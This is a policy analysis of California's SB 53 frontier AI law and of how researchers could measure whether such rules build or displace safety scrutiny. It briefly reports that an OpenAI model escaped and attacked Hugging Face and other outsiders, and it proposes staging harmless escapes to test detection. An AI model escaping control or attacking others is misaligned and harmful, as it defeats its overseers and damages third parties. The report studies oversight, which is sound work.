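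If the minimum standards do cover all AI companies, Kimura's worry about smaller competitors becomes more serious. A test that costs $5 million would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% for one that earns $50 million.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Moses notes that new Californian laws usually take effect the following January, and that an earlier start generally needs a two-thirds vote or another special procedure. Newsom is about to leave office, so much will depend on his successor, Xavier Becerra. A federal law that overrode state AI rules could stop the plan.

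### What the state has built under SB 53

It's hard to tell how well prepared California's Office of Emergency Services is to handle incident reports. There appear to be no public figures for its AI staff or budget, or for how many reports it has received, and its first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. There is also no sign that the state has fined anyone under SB 53.

Officials may know more than the public. The law allows the state to share developers' confidential summaries of internal risks with the legislature, the governor and other agencies. OpenAI's summaries could have warned officials about its testing before July, but nobody has said that they did.

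The office has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who had worked with Ziosi and colleagues on their report about putting SB 53 into practice. But two others who wrote or advised on the report went to Anthropic and OpenAI, companies the state has to compete with for expertise.

The office also helped prepare the November recommendations, which the Government Operations Agency, another state body, wrote with advice from four outside experts. This was a sensible way to get good advice in two months, but we can infer little from it about whether the state's own staff could judge a company's safety tests.

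SB 53 also called for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing, according to a California Assembly analysis. The cluster could eventually let researchers outside the big companies test models themselves, but so far it is only an idea. The California Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2027 to give the legislature a plan, and its *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* lists that deadline but no filed plan.

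### Outside evaluators and dismissed researchers

Outsiders gained more access to the companies in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had agreements with METR and three other groups. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

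Both companies went well beyond what SB 53 requires, which counts against the idea that a narrow law leads firms to do the minimum. But they had other reasons to give outsiders access. Their models had attacked outsiders, they had just promised outside assessments in the White House agreement, and California was considering making evaluations compulsory. Voluntary access, like the White House agreement, could also weaken demand for a law. The companies also chose their own evaluators, as the polluting factories in Gujarat once did, and future managers could end the arrangement.

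Events at OpenAI also suggest the opposite. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

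We can't tell from the public record who is right. But the case matters even if OpenAI followed its policies, because staff who fear for their jobs may tell evaluators less. Even evaluators with the same access to documents as an employee need employees to tell them which ones are important.

It also shows a limit of SB 53's whistleblower protection. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people with the right authority inside the company. It doesn't mention outside evaluators, so a conversation with METR probably isn't covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, had already criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualified. Moses considers the protection relatively good and a low priority for change, but legislators wrote SB 53 before companies let evaluators work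 alongside their staff.

### Did SB 53 build capacity?

In the history of American drug law, the best evidence that an early law had helped was an official using a power it had provided, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. The same test gives mixed results for SB 53:

| Response | What made it possible | Did SB 53 provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's disclosure of the attack | A warning from Hugging Face and OpenAI's own decision | No |
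| OpenAI's request for stricter rules | A state law to amend | Yes |
| Laws on auditors | Separate bills, at least one of them already before the legislature when Newsom signed SB 53 | No |
| Executive order | The governor's powers, and existing duties to strengthen | Partly |
| Investigation and lawsuit | Subpoenas and older laws | Apparently not |
| November recommendations | State agencies and outside experts | Partly |
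| Access for outside evaluators | The companies' own decisions | Apparently not |

SB 53 provided a structure that others could add to. Because it already required companies to have safety frameworks and report incidents, Newsom could ask who should check the frameworks and which incidents the law left out. The refusal to count the July attack made the case for change easier to explain, because people could see which words in the law excluded it. But the law seems to have done little to help officials discover or investigate the attack.

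The timing also suggests that the incidents mattered more than the law. In the ten months between signing SB 53 and learning of the attack, Newsom doesn't seem to have pushed for compulsory audits or a kill switch. He took up both within two months of the disclosure. If experience with the law had been the main cause, he would probably have started sooner, though the law had been in force for less than seven months when the attack became public.

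### What states without such a law did

A state doesn't need a frontier AI law to take an AI company to court. Florida has none, but it sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and more than five months before California did. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* describes a ten-count complaint that blames ChatGPT for harms including suicides and financial fraud. Florida asked for up to $10,000 per violation.

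Florida's case concerns harm to people who used ChatGPT, so it's a poor comparison for the response to an escaped model. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a closer case, in which Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Only three states have passed frontier AI laws, so at least 12 members of the coalition had none. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, was also investigating OpenAI and other developers.

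These cases make it likely that California would have investigated without SB 53. They are less informative about the November recommendations, because a lawsuit or letter deals with what one company has done, while California is planning permanent oversight of a whole industry. SB 53 may explain that difference, but California is also home to many of the leading AI companies, and its officials had been considering such measures for some time. In March 2025 a state working group recommended independent evaluation of models, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025).

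### Did SB 53 delay stronger action?

SB 53 could have delayed stronger rules only if someone held back because the law already existed. That can't explain Newsom's veto of the stricter SB 1047, which came a year before he signed SB 53, when California had no frontier AI law. Since he already opposed a stricter law then, complacency isn't needed to explain why he didn't propose one in early 2026.

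Outside pressure also continued. In May 2026, before the attack, a coalition of over 50 groups asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Campaigners were still unwilling to leave OpenAI to the state after SB 53. They were mainly worried about the company's charitable mission, though, so the request isn't evidence that anyone was watching for escaped models.

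The delay hypothesis is more plausible for the public and for legislators who follow AI less closely. Some may have assumed that a law on catastrophic AI risk would cover a model that escaped and attacked another company, and so seen no need for anything more. Nobody appears to have surveyed Californians before July about what they thought SB 53 covered, and it's now too late to find out because news of the attack will have changed their answers.

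## What measurements would show whether AI rules displace scrutiny or build it?

Unlike California, New York can still survey people before its frontier AI law takes effect in January 2027. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said it was too early to assess how the new transparency laws would affect risk management or actual harm. More time won't help if nobody collects figures to compare. Environmental regulation was already decades old when Coglianese and Bennear (2005), in *Program Evaluation of Environmental Policies*, called research on whether policies had worked "remarkably scarce" compared with the number of policy decisions.

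### Activity, behaviour and outcomes

In *Listening • Learning • Leading*, a framework for Alberta's energy regulator, Coglianese (2015) describes regulation as a chain. A regulator uses staff and money to write rules and inspect firms. This changes how firms behave, which in turn changes outcomes such as injuries.

Government oversight, company testing and harm need separate measures, because a change in one may not lead to a change in the next. California could hire ten engineers to read incident reports without any company testing its models more, and companies could test more without preventing any harm. Harm matters most, but the disasters that SB 53 covers are rare, so several years could pass without one whether or not the law works. A study of vigilance therefore has to rely mainly on behaviour, such as how much companies test their models.

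Recording all three links doesn't show that the regulator caused a change. Coglianese says that showing causation requires random assignment or a statistical method that comes close to it, such as difference-in-differences.

### What to measure in each group

Both hypotheses predict that companies will do more of what a law requires. Their predictions differ on the hazards, firms and precautions that the law leaves out, so those are the most useful things to measure.

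| Group | Measure | If the law displaces scrutiny | If the law builds scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Businesses that test a model themselves before using it | Fewer | More |
| Users | People who check AI advice on uncovered matters, such as medicine | Fewer | As many or more |
| Firms | Staff-days spent testing for uncovered hazards | Fall relative to unregulated firms | Rise, as new staff and tools find other uses |
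| Firms | Reports of near misses that the law doesn't require | Fewer | More |
| Public and legislators | Concern about uncovered hazards among people who have heard of the law | Falls | Holds steady or rises |
| Public and legislators | Bills and hearings on uncovered hazards | Fewer than in similar states | More, using evidence gathered under the law |
| Regulators | Technical staff who can judge a company's tests | Few, and busy with paperwork | More, with time to look for new risks |
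| Regulators | Dangers that officials find before anyone else reports them | Fewer | More |
| Outside investigators | Independent evaluations published on uncovered hazards | Fewer | More |

Researchers have to ask specifically about hazards the rules don't cover, as the CPSC did when it collected reports of fires from every type of lighter. A state that records only the incidents its law defines can't learn whether other incidents have become more common.

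### Numbers that mislead

Incident reports are the most tempting measure and among the hardest to interpret. The number of reports is

*incidents × share the company notices × share of those it reports*

Suppose companies have 40 incidents in the year before a law, notice a quarter of them, and report all 10 that they notice. The next year they have 20 incidents but notice three-quarters of them, so they report 15. Reports have risen by half although incidents have fallen by half.

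To separate how many incidents occur from how many staff catch, an outside tester could stage harmless escapes inside companies' test environments and count how many the staff catch. If they catch 75%, then 15 reports would mean about 20 real incidents. The staged escapes would have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, and the estimate would still leave out incidents that a company notices but hides. A simpler measure is the share of known incidents that the developer noticed before an outsider told it. OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack before an outsider told it, so that incident would lower its share.

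Incident counts from different places may not be comparable either. Coglianese describes a pipeline safety review, commissioned in 2012, that was meant to compare leaks in Alberta with leaks elsewhere. The reviewers could not do this because jurisdictions had different rules about which incidents companies had to report. AI laws have the same problem, since a break-in that injures nobody may count in Europe but not in California. Offshore oil regulators from about a dozen countries dealt with this problem by agreeing on common definitions of events such as fires and gas releases.

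The length of a company's safety framework is a poor measure too. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through 12 revisions of frameworks from seven AI developers. The revisions added 173 commitments, but they also made 306 material changes to existing ones, and 230 of those changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Anyone who counted only the additions would have missed these changes and thought that the companies were promising more.

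Even a sensible measure becomes less reliable once companies know that officials are watching it. A developer can enlarge its safety team by giving existing engineers a new job title. Coglianese advises regulators to choose measures that are hard to manipulate, and warns against choosing them because the data are easy to collect. Page counts and job titles are easy to collect, but time spent testing for biased hiring decisions is better evidence of scrutiny, though harder to find out.

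AI also changes so quickly that researchers will have to keep replacing their tests. A hacking test that challenged models in 2025 may be useless in 2027, but results from a new test can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Running both tests on the same models for a while would help researchers link the two sets of results.

### Comparing states that act at different times

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) shows how to compare states that pass AI laws at different times. It tests whether candidates used less AI-generated material once their state had a law about it, compared with candidates in that state before the law and candidates in other states in the same year. Because some laws started partway through a year, a candidate counts as regulated only if the election came after the law took effect. Candidates in the same state are not independent of each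 other, so the study doesn't treat each one as a separate test of that state's law.

A study of frontier AI laws could follow the same plan:

1. Before the next law starts, survey residents, businesses and state agencies in every state, and repeat the survey every six months.
2. Record both the day the governor signs each law and the day it takes effect, since people may respond to either.
3. Compare the change in each state that adopts a law with the change over the same months in states without one.
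4. Check that the two groups of states were moving in parallel beforehand.

The main problem with comparing states is that developers operate in all of them. If SB 53 makes a company test a model more thoroughly, people in Texas get the better-tested model too, so comparing California with Texas would not show the law's effect on the company. The comparison works only for things that can differ between states, such as what residents believe, what legislators propose and how carefully local businesses check the models they buy. California's law can influence even these in Texas, because Texans read news about California.

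Incidents are a smaller problem when researchers compare states, because an attack that alarms every state equally doesn't affect the differences between them. An attack could still distort the comparison if it caused more alarm in states that already have a law, perhaps because officials there talk about it more. With only three such states, one unusually outspoken governor could change the result.

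### Comparing companies on either side of a threshold

SB 53 imposes most of its duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A study could compare companies above and below that threshold, much as Johnson compared workplaces on either side of OSHA's cutoff for press releases.

*How to Design Rules for Ex-Post Evaluation* (Kay and Migueis, 2025) describes how researchers have used such thresholds in banking. One study compared banks above and below the size at which a federal limit on debit-card fees applied. The covered banks lost much of their fee income but made up more than 90% of the loss by charging depositors more. Researchers would have missed this side effect if they had examined only debit-card fees, and a study of AI companies should look for similar effects.

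Researchers would first collect each developer's revenue and testing effort from before the legislature took up the law. They would then compare how testing changed at companies somewhat above and somewhat below $500 million in revenue. Some companies may stay below the line on purpose, for instance by delaying a product. These are probably the companies that most dislike oversight, so including them in the lower group would bias the comparison. Sorting companies by their earlier revenue instead of their current revenue reduces this bias.

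The number of developers just below a rule's revenue threshold can also show whether they are avoiding it. If the threshold is $500 million, and six developers have revenue between $400 million and $500 million but only one has between $500 million and $600 million, some of the six are probably limiting their revenue to stay exempt. Researchers have used similar clusters of banks just under size limits to estimate how costly the banks found the rules.

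The biggest problem with comparing covered and uncovered developers is that there are so few of them. Six developers can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if the rules had no effect, there would be a one in 20 chance that all three covered developers cut their testing for hazards outside the rules by more than any of the three uncovered developers did. The EU's lower computing threshold covers more models, but most of their developers also sell in the United States, where other rules may apply to them.

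A developer with $300 million in revenue that expects to double it next year may start complying before it reaches the revenue threshold, which would make the law's effect look too small. Frontier developers below the threshold already have to report critical incidents, so the comparison measures only the effect of the extra duties on large developers.

### Building a test into the rule

Legislators can make later research easier by applying a rule in stages. Kay and Migueis give the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which in 2000 moved stocks to decimal prices in stages so that it could measure the effect on trading.

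If California makes outside audits compulsory, it could choose at random which developers are audited first. Researchers could then compare audited companies with those still waiting, and any incident in the meantime would be equally likely to involve either group. The comparison would still include few companies and would end once all of them had been audited. A year might be long enough to see companies move staff from uncovered hazards to covered ones, but too short to see whether they later hire more people and look for new dangers.

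Voluntary schemes are less useful for this purpose because companies that opt in, such as those that choose an approved auditor under SB 813, may already be more careful than the rest. The same problem made the Cyber Essentials insurance figures hard to interpret.

California could also collect better data under its existing law. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists choices the state faces in implementing SB 53, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The state could ask developers to describe their testing under common headings, including some for hazards the law doesn't cover. Companies might refuse to answer questions that SB 53 doesn't require them to answer, but the refusals would help show how much they disclose voluntarily.

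### Describing a real law to random groups

The effect on public opinion is the easiest to test, because researchers can survey thousands of people and decide at random what each one reads. An experiment on SB 53 could have four groups:

- The first reads nothing about the law.
- The second reads a headline saying that California has passed an AI safety law.
- The third reads an accurate summary of what the law covers.
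- The fourth reads the same summary and a list of what the law leaves out.

All participants then say how worried they are about several dangers, which ones they think the law covers, and whether they want further laws. To measure behavior too, the researchers could show them an AI-written answer to a medical question and count how many click to check its source.

If the headline makes people less worried about bad medical advice and less likely to check the source, that favours the lulling hypothesis, especially if the fourth group shows no such drop. If it makes people more supportive of laws about other AI dangers, that favours the hypothesis that a first law builds support for more. Lower demand for the measures already in SB 53 would not favour either hypothesis, because the thermostat model predicts it even if nobody has become complacent.

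Researchers need about 1,570 people in each of four groups, or nearly 6,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in support from 50% to 45%.

Because people are assigned to groups at random, an incident during the survey affects every group alike. The main weakness is that the experiment measures reactions to a few sentences, while the public hears about a real law from politicians and journalists over months. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasts, but not how it would change if a governor called the law a complete solution. A shocking incident could also make the result out of date soon after the survey ends.

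### Coding company documents

Zhu's study is a good starting point for measuring what companies promise. A larger version would work like this:

1. Collect every version of each document, including unannounced replacements. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without giving them a new version label.
2. Divide each version into separate commitments and match them with those in the next version.
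3. Mark each commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or new, and note whether it concerns a hazard that the law covers.
4. Hide the dates and company names from the people doing the marking where possible, and have at least two of them mark the same passages.
5. Compare changes before and after the law takes effect, and between covered and uncovered developers.

Researchers can't rely on companies' own summaries for this. By Zhu's stricter standard, the summaries failed to identify 64% of material changes and missed weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger level partly by AI doubling the pace of research. It dropped that figure from a later version but said in the announcement that it had "sharpened" its danger levels.

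Zhu also compared revisions before and after SB 53 took effect. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%, while the share that companies' summaries did not identify rose from 60% to 67%. Zhu draws no conclusion about the law's effect, because the second comparison uses three revisions from before the law and five from after it.

All the independent checks on Zhu's coding used language models, so human coders should repeat some of them. The models' codes mostly matched Zhu's on whether a commitment had become weaker. They matched less often on whether a company had properly announced the change, so the figures on weakening are more reliable than those on disclosure.

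Rapid progress in AI is the main threat to this design. A company may drop a promise because its models have become too capable for the test it describes. A developer might also promise less in writing to avoid penalties under SB 53 while testing as much as before, so researchers need to measure actual testing as well as study documents.

The documents Zhu studied deal with catastrophic risks, which are mostly what SB 53 covers. To find out whether companies neglect other hazards, researchers would also have to code documents on subjects such as medical advice and bias.

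### A worked example

Suppose researchers persuade ten developers to record how many staff-days they spend testing each major model. Five are covered by a new law and five aren't. The figures are averages for the year before the law and the year after:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers, covered hazards | 100 | 170 | +70 |
| Covered developers, uncovered hazards | 100 | 110 | +10 |
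| Other developers, covered hazards | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Other developers, uncovered hazards | 100 | 130 | +30 |

Testing increased even at developers outside the law, perhaps because models had become more capable. Difference-in-differences subtracts that increase from the change at developers the law covers. By this measure, the law appears to have added 40 staff-days of testing on covered hazards (70 − 30) and taken 20 from uncovered ones (10 − 30). A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the law made the developers it covers more careful about both.

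These numbers are evidence of displacement, since covered developers cut one day of testing for uncovered hazards for every two days they added for covered ones. They still did 20 more days of testing in total. The law has done net harm if a day of testing for uncovered hazards prevents more than twice as much harm as a day of testing for covered ones. Otherwise, the developers may have been right to move their staff.

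The conclusion also depends on the margin of error, which is likely to be wide with ten companies:

| Estimated effect on testing for uncovered hazards | What it favours |
|---|---|
| −20 staff-days, give or take 10 | Displacement |
| +20 staff-days, give or take 10 | Capacity building |
| 0 staff-days, give or take 5 | Neither, because the law affected little beyond what it covers |
| −20 staff-days, give or take 30 | Undecided |

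If testing for uncovered hazards lags after a law takes effect, the law may not be the cause. Suppose the law took effect in January and a covered developer's model escaped in July. If the lag began in February, the law is the likelier cause. If it began in August, developers may have moved staff to deal with escapes and would have done so even without the law. Monthly records could show when the lag began, which yearly averages would hide.

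Researchers should also keep measuring for several years, because a company may have to take people off other work in the first year to meet its new duties. If the effect on hazards the rules don't cover went from −20 staff-days in the first year to zero in the second and +15 in the third, the early loss would seem to come from diverting staff while the company built a larger testing team. That explanation would be hard to believe if the effect stayed at −20.
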